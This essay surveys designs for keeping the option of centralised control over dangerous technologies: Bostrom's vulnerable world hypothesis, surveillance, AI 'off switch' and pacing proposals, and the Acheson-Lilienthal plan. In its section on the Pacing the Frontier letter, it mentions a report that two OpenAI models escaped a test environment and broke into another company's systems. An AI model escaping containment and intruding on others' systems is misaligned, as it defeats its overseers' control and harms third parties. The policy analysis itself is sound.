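# Institutional designs that keep the option of centralised control over dangerous technologies

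## What it means to keep the option of control

Some technologies may prove so dangerous that governments will want to monitor everyone who uses them or put them under a single controller. Nobody can say in advance which technologies will need such control, or when. A government could impose tight control now, on a guess, or wait until the danger is clear. Various institutional designs between these two options prepare the means of control (legal powers, inspectors, ways to cut off supplies) but use them little or not at all until they are needed.

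A thought experiment shows what such preparation would have to handle. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this case "easy nukes".

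In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard first tries secrecy. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he has to tell them why, and each explanation spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It can't give its reasons, but the students it has thrown out try to guess them, and some guess right. Physicists abroad discover the method independently. Banning the materials works no better, because civilisation needs metal, and shards of glass would remain long after a ban. The remaining option is to police people through paid informants, home raids, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot execution for possession. Bostrom calls this scenario optimistic, although many cities still burn.

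In that story, every measure comes after the discovery. For things to go better, some authority would have needed to be able, beforehand, to see what individuals were doing with ordinary objects and get officers to them within hours, with a legal basis for both. Other countries would have needed the same, because one unwatched country would be enough for a disaster. It is hard to imagine a parliament in 1932 voting for any of this against a danger no one could yet describe.

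### Conditional stabilisation

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) call this aim "conditional stabilization" in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They discuss superintelligence, AI that greatly outstrips human abilities, and one of their worries is that it might help somebody invent a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build. They want governance in such a world to ensure, among other things, that if global coordination would fail catastrophically without drastic stabilising measures, those measures are taken in time to prevent the failure. They define stabilising as either centralising control of the dangerous technology or running a monitoring regime that detects and intercepts any destructive move before it succeeds.

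They give three examples of what the option might be: the ability to establish a singleton, to institute intensive global surveillance, or to strictly suppress the spread of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge. The option has to be feasible "for some actor or actors", which is loose enough to include both a world parliament and a lone superpower.

The "if … then" condition also works in only one direction. It requires drastic action when catastrophe threatens but doesn't forbid it at other times, so a permanent police state would technically comply. An option differs from plain control because it also requires that drastic measures stay unused unless catastrophe would otherwise follow. Conditional stabilisation is worth arguing about only if it includes both requirements, and much of the disagreement is over whether any institution can be trusted to meet the second.

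*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the singleton, the strangest of the three examples, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce. A singleton need not be monolithic, and people inside one might live much as they do in a liberal state. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is why the idea often comes up in this context. The drawback is that, unlike one bad state among many, a bad singleton has no rivals to overtake it, nowhere else for its people to go, and no better-run neighbours to serve as a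 model for reformers.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

How much is worth giving up to keep this option depends on how likely something like easy nukes is. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it, and no one can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

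Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to compare the harm with people's objections to surveillance and world government, and he thinks reasonable people would drop those objections to prevent harms much smaller than extinction.

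The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands, and it has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even the most widely condemned acts virtually impossible. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Finally, people have varied motives. Most pursue money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

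Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false. An option of control is worth having under roughly this kind of uncertainty, because someone sure that the hypothesis was true would want the controls running before the black ball appears, while someone sure that it was false would have no use for them.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, by how the damage comes about. They call for quite different remedies.

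| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can carry it out | "Easy nukes" | Policing of individuals, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something hugely destructive | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power shoots first escapes retaliation | Enforceable agreement between states |
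| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage that adds up | "Worse global warming": a rise of 15 or 20 °C where the real forecast is about 3 °C | Agreement between states, with ordinary enforcement at home |
| 0 | A technology hides a risk, and well-coordinated people use it in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | Better risk assessment, provided that others also hold back |

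Type 1 vulnerabilities are the main argument for surveillance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred by any punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people, and easy nukes would let each of them destroy a city. Halving their number would help only a little. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause devastation with a given technology. It might be one or hundreds, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude. Halving the number of undeterrable people moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of two). If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the risk falls by roughly 5 to 10 per cent, which is the range he gives. He concludes that only the ability to intercept people in the act would be enough.

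For type 2a that ability is close to useless, because the dangerous parties are the governments that would do the policing. It may even do harm, since Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states relied on strong domestic control for taxes, conscription and propaganda. He thinks some power must be able to hold states to a bargain. Type 2b also needs a bargain between states, but usually no intrusive monitoring, because emissions take years to build up and a government can penalise polluters afterwards.

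However, the worst type 1 cases also need agreement between states. A type 1 technology that lets one person start a pandemic would require policing in every country, and a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others.

An option to impose control is poorly suited to Type 0, because a hidden mistake gives nobody a reason to use emergency powers until it is too late. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, American scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

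### The parts of an option

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell later at an agreed price. The holder pays for it now, may never use it, and loses it on a set date. An option of control is similar, but has no set date. It expires once the technology has spread so far that an order to stop would no longer work. Keeping the option requires someone with the authority to give that order, a means of detecting the dangerous activity, and a means of enforcing the order. It also requires a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or facility that the activity can't do without, and a trigger, meaning the event or finding that permits the option's use.

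These parts can fail separately. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to the public model resumed on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the bypass of its safeguards that the government had cited. The chokepoint was nearly ideal, since one firm could shut off all access. The authority and the trigger were weaker, because the government improvised with export-control powers, did not publish the directive, and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

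Perez also tried to find out which part is usually missing. Two language models, following a protocol fixed in advance, coded 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop at all in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for systems that act on their own. Machine coding of incident reports is imprecise, and none of these incidents was a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, but the finding suggests that creating the legal power to stop a system and building the technical means to do it are separate tasks.

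The chokepoint depends on luck more than any other part does. Fissile material is the chokepoint for nuclear weapons, but easy nukes would have none, because glass, metal and batteries would be everywhere before the danger was known. For AI, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, as the main point of intervention. An authority could limit access to large quantities of advanced chips, monitor the work they do, or shut them off.

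Detection becomes harder when several parties have to stop together. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Enforcement faces a related problem, which Perez raises about AI agents. Stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

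A trigger can go wrong by failing to fire or by firing without cause. Perez's example of the first is an escalator in a Massachusetts railway station, where in February 2026 a man lay caught at the bottom for more than twenty minutes while people walked past a marked stop button that any of them had the authority to press. He died ten days later. The hazard there was visible, whereas the triggers under discussion for dangerous technologies are much less clear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the trigger Anthropic names is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. The company also reports that it already delegates a growing share of its development work to AI, so a laboratory may cross that line gradually.

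Some controls also work only for a limited time. Bostrom observes that a black-ball technology might at first require special equipment and expertise, so that for several years only people in a certain kind of laboratory could use it. Screening laboratory staff would help during those years, but not after an average person could master the technique. *Technical Requirements* points out that controls on AI training lose much of their relevance once a dangerous system has been trained, and governance then has to address how the system is run. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that rival states can probably see one another's AI projects fairly well today because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

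### Holding the option and exercising it

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, distinguish the capacity to stop frontier AI development from the use of that capacity. An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure with which the world could stop development on demand. A "Halt" is the stop itself. They want the switch soon and the halt eventually, but they say that building the switch should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt. Anthropic, which is still developing frontier systems, asks for something milder. Its June 2026 statement, quoted in Scientific American, says the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" such work.

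"Uncontroversial" seems too strong a word for a working switch, which requires somebody to know where the chips are and what they are doing every day, even if nobody ever uses it. Bostrom concedes a similar point about surveillance. He thinks a state could build the capacity for real-time interception and at first use hardly any of it, but that even on standby such a system would bring some of the harms of actual use. It would also create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever later controlled the system could use it in full. The burden also depends on the chokepoint. Monitoring uranium enrichment plants affects few people, but if nuclear weapons were easy to make, everybody would have to be monitored.

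People have taken four positions on this trade-off. Some would build the capacity for control early and hold it in reserve, because they think there may be no time to build it once the danger is visible. Others would limit dangerous development to a few groups, so that there is less to monitor. A third camp distrusts any central holder of such power and would spread capability widely while investing in defence. A fourth accepts control capacity only with built-in limits, such as a requirement that several independent parties consent before anyone can use it.

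Their supporters disagree about values, but much of the disagreement is about factual questions that can be checked against the historical record. The first is whether governments can limit the spread of a dangerous capability and catch those who break the limits. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons provide decades of evidence on this, and AI provides a few years. The second is whether the holders of emergency powers and surveillance systems misuse them, and how often. The third is whether someone entitled to use the option of control would do so in time when it was needed.

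## The case for building control capacity early and holding it in reserve

Bostrom doubts that governments could build stronger controls in time if they waited until a black ball came into view, so he rejects waiting as a plan. Until then, they would leave their police and treaties as they are. He sees the appeal of waiting, which is the cheapest plan, because nobody would pay for surveillance or world government that turned out to be pointless.

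### The argument from lead time

He compares how long it takes to build a means of control with the lead time, the time between recognising a danger and when control must be working. Waiting is safe only if the lead time is longer.

Agreements between states can take decades. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers lived with the risk that a crisis or an accident could annihilate them at any time. Scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have cut that risk substantially, and Bostrom estimates it could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on a more dangerous technology to bring agreement. The greater danger might push governments to act where the nuclear risk did not, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat or stay out. Even when a deal is possible, diplomats have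 to explain why it is necessary, answer objections, settle the details and set up a body to run it. While they are persuading one reluctant government, another may change its mind.

Surveillance is somewhat quicker to build, because states are already getting better at watching their own citizens. But a system reliable enough to catch a lone attacker who is still preparing would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support for it.

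The warning may be far shorter than either. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a result last week and a blogger is now posting a way for anyone to use it for mass killing. Controls would have to work within days or even hours. The lead time could also be negative, if people can plausibly deny the danger until it strikes, or if officials cannot explain it without revealing how to cause the harm. Bostrom concludes that in such cases the means of control must exist before anyone knows what they will be needed for.

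This argument is good for technologies whose lead time is shorter than the time needed to build control capacity. Bostrom shows that such technologies are conceivable, but he doesn't show that they are common. One of his footnotes mentions a case that went better, in which states recognised the damage to the ozone layer and dealt with it through the Montreal Protocol. Some parts of control capacity also take longer to prepare than others. A parliament can pass an emergency law in a week, but training a corps of inspectors or negotiating a treaty takes longer. Strictly, then, the argument supports starting early on the slow parts, rather than building everything early.

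Short lead times are also a problem for the option itself, because if control has to be working within hours, whoever can activate it has only hours to judge whether the threat is real.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's answer to the timing problem is for states to build the surveillance in advance and keep it on standby. To show what full use would look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", a name he says is intentionally Orwellian. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the software flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People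 may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them, and both software and human overseers watch the officers.

Bostrom then writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When the paper appeared in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion a year. That was less than 1 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Bostrom does not specify a measure, but the difference is too small to affect his point that money would not be the main obstacle.

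The average misleads more than the choice of measure does. In a country with an income of $1,000 a head, $140 a year is 14 per cent of income, but it is only 38 cents a day. If a freedom officer costs $10 an hour, that buys a little over two minutes of an officer's time per person per day, leaving nothing for cameras. Machines would have to do nearly all the monitoring, so their error rate would largely determine how many innocent people officers visited.

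Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. But a government that kept its Panopticon switched off would bear the cost without these savings, so each year its finance ministry would have a legitimate reason to switch it on.

It is also unclear what "switched off" would mean. If the lead time might be only hours, people would already need to have the tags, the network would need to be running, and the officers would need to be trained and on call. Standby would then differ from full use by little more than a software setting and the law governing it.

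### Turnkey totalitarianism and the reply from calm

Bostrom concedes most of this. He quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez worried that even if the police scrupulously respected the law for many years, the cameras would be difficult to remove and too dangerous if control passed to people who wanted to use them against the public, whether through panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom agrees that anyone who builds a system for turnkey totalitarianism runs a risk, even if they don't intend to use it that way.

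His main reply is that the risk of totalitarianism has to be compared with what would happen otherwise. A careful project begun "at a time of comparative calm" might lower that risk overall by pre-empting one begun in a crisis by people with worse intentions. He adds that even a net increase in the risk might be worth accepting for protection against type 1 technologies.

The reply depends on the careful system replacing the bad one. That is plausible if a frightened government uses whatever already works. But it might also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards, and building early would then only have spared it the work of building the system itself. Bostrom lists other ways a well-meant project could go wrong. Somebody might subvert it during construction, its flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, or it might inspire imitations elsewhere that lack its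 democratic safeguards.

Bostrom's argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states when civilisation is at stake. But he says that the argument does not require fully legitimate means. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be sufficient.

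The hypothesis is a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He reaches no overall verdict and leaves it to further work to weigh this reason against the others. He thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, such as closer tracking of key materials and equipment in biotechnology.

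### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows what such a weighing would involve. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that, in the next ten years, a catastrophe will occur unless a government takes control of some technology, and set the harm from that catastrophe at 100 units. Suppose also that the government has a 60 per cent chance of imposing control successfully if it builds the capacity for control early, but only a 10 per cent chance if it waits. Building early then reduces the expected harm by 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 1 unit.

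Now suppose that having the system adds 0.1 per cent a year to the chance of some grave abuse, such as a lasting dictatorship, which would mean a loss of 80. Over ten years the added chance is about 1 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.8. Upkeep brings the total to 0.9, which makes building early slightly better.

| Assumptions | Gain | Abuse | Upkeep | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
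| Chance of abuse doubled | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Chance that the world needs control halved | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Early building raises success to 90 per cent | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Early building also averts a crude crisis system | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.5 |

The answer reverses if the yearly chance of abuse rises by more than an eighth, since the two sides balance at 0.1125 per cent. Nobody can estimate such a probability even to within a factor of two, so a calculation of this kind can't settle the matter.

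Bostrom's reply about calm and panic bears on the 0.1 per cent figure, which is an *added* chance of abuse and so should be net of any abuse that early building prevents. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance over the decade that a scare drives an unprepared government to throw together a crude system, and that one in ten such systems ends in the same grave abuse. The chance of abuse by this route is then 0.5 per cent. If early building prevents all of it, the expected harm from abuse falls by half, as in the last row, but if early building prevents none of it, the reply gives no reason to build early.

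The risk of abuse also depends heavily on what the government builds, and it would be far smaller if the technology had a good chokepoint. This is one reason people who would never support a Panopticon may support reserve capacity for such a technology. Most of the recent argument has been about advanced AI, which is one example.

### The option to halt AI

Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt that might last for decades, but they recognise that there is not enough political will for it now. They therefore mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt" by building the Off Switch first.

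The proposed switch for halting AI would have several levels, covering different AI activities and lengths of time, so that an authority could respond differently to criminal misuse and to a runaway AI system. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. A halt could begin with emergency measures against an immediate danger, continue as a pause of months or years, and become a long moratorium once the institutions for one existed. The technical means would mostly involve control of chips.

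Barnett and Scher acknowledge that much of the design is still missing. Their open questions include whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could legally do so, how far AI capabilities can spread before a switch becomes unworkable, and which components the world must develop well in advance and which it could add at short notice. Answering the last question would show how much of the switch the lead-time argument supports building early.

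They concede that a coordinated switch could serve authoritarian ends ("turnkey totalitarianism"), and they propose to reduce the danger through a multilateral treaty with the same obligations for every party. They argue that a halt imposed by one country after winning the AI race would concentrate power far more. That comparison is fair, but their case is weaker against the other alternatives. When they rate their four scenarios for the risk of a bad "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, they give the Off Switch and halt the same medium rating as continued private development with light regulation. They favour the switch because they think its lower risks of war, misuse and loss of control over AI outweigh everything else.

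In June 2026, Anthropic made its milder request, for an option to slow down or pause so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up with the technology (quoted in Scientific American). Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told CNN that his position was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026).

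Critics thought Anthropic's statement was insincere. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who accused the company of warning about catastrophe and then racing ahead anyway. The AI researcher Gary Marcus connected the statement to Anthropic's planned sale of shares and said the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take".

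Marcus has a point about incentives. A company can praise an option without giving anything up, but building one means letting outsiders see what it is doing and accepting that they may tell it to stop. Three months later Anthropic did agree to a small part of this, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for pacing the industry. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, notes that only one of the plan's three steps was a commitment, which was to admit outside evaluators to the company's offices, with access badges and laptops. The other two were requests to everyone else. Still, a brake's value to the public doesn't depend on whether the company recommending it is sincere.

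### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,200 signatories. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

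The staff who signed the letter do not request a pause, and they name no trigger, deadline or body that would hold the power. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, mistakenly reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow AI development. The mistake is understandable, because the letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. It also shows a practical difficulty with reserve capacity, since the public may confuse a request for the ability to slow development with a request to slow it now.

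The letter's narrow wording let people sign who disagree about much else. Leo Gao of OpenAI comments on the letter's website that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow it down to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that his colleague Joshua Achiam does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become sprawling. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, mainly wants it to become common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis, which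 is also Bostrom's argument for building the capacity while conditions are calm.

The letter's signatories include several chief scientists and company founders, but they are a small part of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made on the evening of 28 July. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future".

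This broad support helps get the work started, but it would probably not last past the first decision about when to use the tools, because Gao would want to use them early and Sawyer might never want to.

### Five tests for preparation

The letter leaves open what preparation should consist of. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, took up that question. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI would outweigh the harms, particularly if governments do it badly. They still favour some preparation now, partly because the risks are serious and partly because they fear that a political backlash against AI would otherwise produce ill-considered measures such as broad bans on new data centres. In Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they set five tests for any preparatory policy:

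1. It should target only those development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. It should be cheap, or clearly beneficial, even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive.
4. It should not systematically put the more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.
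5. It should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

Among these tests, the requirement of low cost limits the upkeep term in the calculation above, and the ban on misusable apparatus limits the abuse term. The High-tech Panopticon might be cheap enough if it saved as much on policing as Bostrom hopes, but it would violate the ban on misusable apparatus. It would also violate any equivalent of the targeting rule, since it watches everybody.

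Fist and colleagues find 23 measures that they think pass. These include public disclosure of how AI companies manage the risks of automated research, more technical expertise in government, and faster work on verification technologies that would let parties who distrust each other check compliance with an agreement. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally. If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would define danger thresholds in advance. Once a company crossed one, incentives would push it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

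The tests exclude dangerous preparations well, but they are less good at ensuring that enough preparation takes place. A government could adopt disclosure rules, hire experts and fund research on verification, and still be unable to stop a single training run. The power to stop one is the part most open to misuse, so it is the hardest to reconcile with the fifth test. People who accept the lead-time argument in full will want that power in place too, while those who worry mainly about abuse will be content with measures that shorten the time needed to build it. Fist and colleagues are closer to the second group, and their approach would probably be enough for a technology with years of warning.

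### Capacity that invites use

The obvious objection is that a power kept in reserve will not stay in reserve. Officials look for uses for a system they have paid for, and each new use makes the next one seem normal. Some of the people who want to build the capacity to halt AI development, including Barnett and Scher, say openly that they hope the world will eventually use it. Someone who opposes a halt may reasonably suspect that "preserving the option" is the first step towards one.

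Supporters answer that governments will use cruder measures in a crisis if they haven't prepared for it. Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. In a footnote he suggests that a prepared state could instead make listed suspects wear freedom tags, which would be grim but better than prison. The AI researcher Dawn Song, who signed the letter covered in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, says in that article that nobody can reliably build such capabilities during a crisis. Mowshowitz predicts that companies and states that leave coordination until late will either fail to coordinate or have to rely on much worse mechanisms. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users is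 a mild example of an improvised measure.

This answer is persuasive about crises, but the objection is mostly about the ordinary years between them. A government that prepares has to guard its system every year, even when nothing happens, and Sanchez's cameras are troubling largely because nobody would take them down. In the illustrative calculation, if the danger passes after ten years but the system remains for another twenty, the expected harm from abuse rises by about 1.6 and upkeep by 0.2, with no further benefit. Building early is then clearly the worse choice. The case for reserve capacity is therefore much stronger when a government can dismantle what it built.

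The temptation to use a control system also depends on what else it can do. A camera in every home would help a government find its critics, catch tax evaders and settle private scores, whereas a mechanism for shutting down large clusters of AI chips would help little with any of these. Its holder might still be tempted to use it, most likely to cripple a commercial competitor or a rival state while claiming to act for safety.

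## The case for keeping dangerous development in few hands

A technology is easier to control when only a few people can develop it. Bostrom gives the example of DNA synthesis. If every laboratory can buy a machine that makes DNA to order, anyone who wants to prevent the assembly of a dangerous virus has to watch every laboratory. He suggests leaving the work to a small number of closely monitored companies, which would make DNA for everyone else. If a particular sequence turned out to be dangerous, officials would then need to contact only those companies.

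Developers who distrust one another can also verify an agreement more easily when there are few of them. If five laboratories agree to stop a line of research and each checks on the other four, they need 20 checks. A hundred laboratories would need 9,900. A shared inspectorate would cut those figures to five and a hundred, which is still a twentyfold difference.

People who take this position would restrict a dangerous activity early, so that centralised control remains possible. This requires far less surveillance than the High-tech Panopticon, but it means denying most people access to a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and somebody has to choose who keeps access. They also can't expect the restriction to last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima with help from spies in the Manhattan Project, and Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded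 without them within another year or two.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use an imagined case to show how well-meaning actors can do harm merely because there are many of them. In it, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects the benefits to outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost a degree. All twenty may want what is best for the world, but the most optimistic nation decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of twenty estimates is probably too optimistic.

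If n actors decide independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of disaster is about 63 per cent with a hundred actors and about 5 per cent with five.

The 1 per cent is only an illustration. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from how bad the project really is. In their model, each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one. If the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. If the project is only slightly harmful, someone will nearly always think it worthwhile.

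In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one person to do it. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly because he thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The formula may overstate the benefit of concentration, because it holds p constant as n falls. Five developers in a race may each take risks that none of a hundred unhurried developers would take. If racing raises p to 18 per cent, five developers are about as dangerous as a hundred were at 1 per cent. The few who choose to pursue a technology may also be those who worry least about it. In a related point about voting, Bostrom and colleagues note that some people who could have acquired a capability never develop it, because they decide that using it would be a mistake.

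Reducing the number of actors is only one way to counter the unilateralist's curse. An actor who knows about the curse can demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In one version of the model, the best rule for a group of four is for each member to act only if their own estimate of the action's value exceeds 1, rather than zero. A group can also vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year.

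One rule the paper considers, half seriously, is that the tallest person decides for everyone. This removes the group's bias towards action, because height has nothing to do with optimism, but it offers no protection if the tallest person has bad judgement. A single developer with a monopoly is in the same position as the tallest person. In the simulations, a majority vote came close to the result that perfect knowledge would have produced.

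Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Dissidents acting alone have brought about much of what people now regard as progress, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. One reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up this concession. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that people wrongly assume the curse affects every group of agents. Both replies are fair warnings against applying the argument to ordinary science or journalism. They matter less for a black ball, because the benefits of many bold acts can't make up for one that devastates civilisation.

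### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

The most complete design for keeping a dangerous technology in few hands dates from 1946. That January, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study safeguards for atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. After about seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed what became the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

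The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 describes how its board of consultants began with the arrangement most people had in mind, a treaty banning atomic bombs and inspectors to catch cheats, and unanimously gave it up. Producing nuclear fuel and producing bomb material are largely the same process, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. One plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank, keep track of where scientists worked, and understand the technology as well as the operators did. Few people with that knowledge would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Each nation, fearing that its rivals were cheating, would also have a reason to start a secret programme.

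Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than any nation, should own and run all the dangerous work. It would have a monopoly on mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium in reactors, and research on atomic explosives. With a licence and a little supervision, states and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, run small research reactors, and generate electricity in certain power reactors.

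This was possible because nobody could make a bomb or a power reactor without uranium. The consultants remarked that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, a scenario close to Bostrom's "easy nukes".

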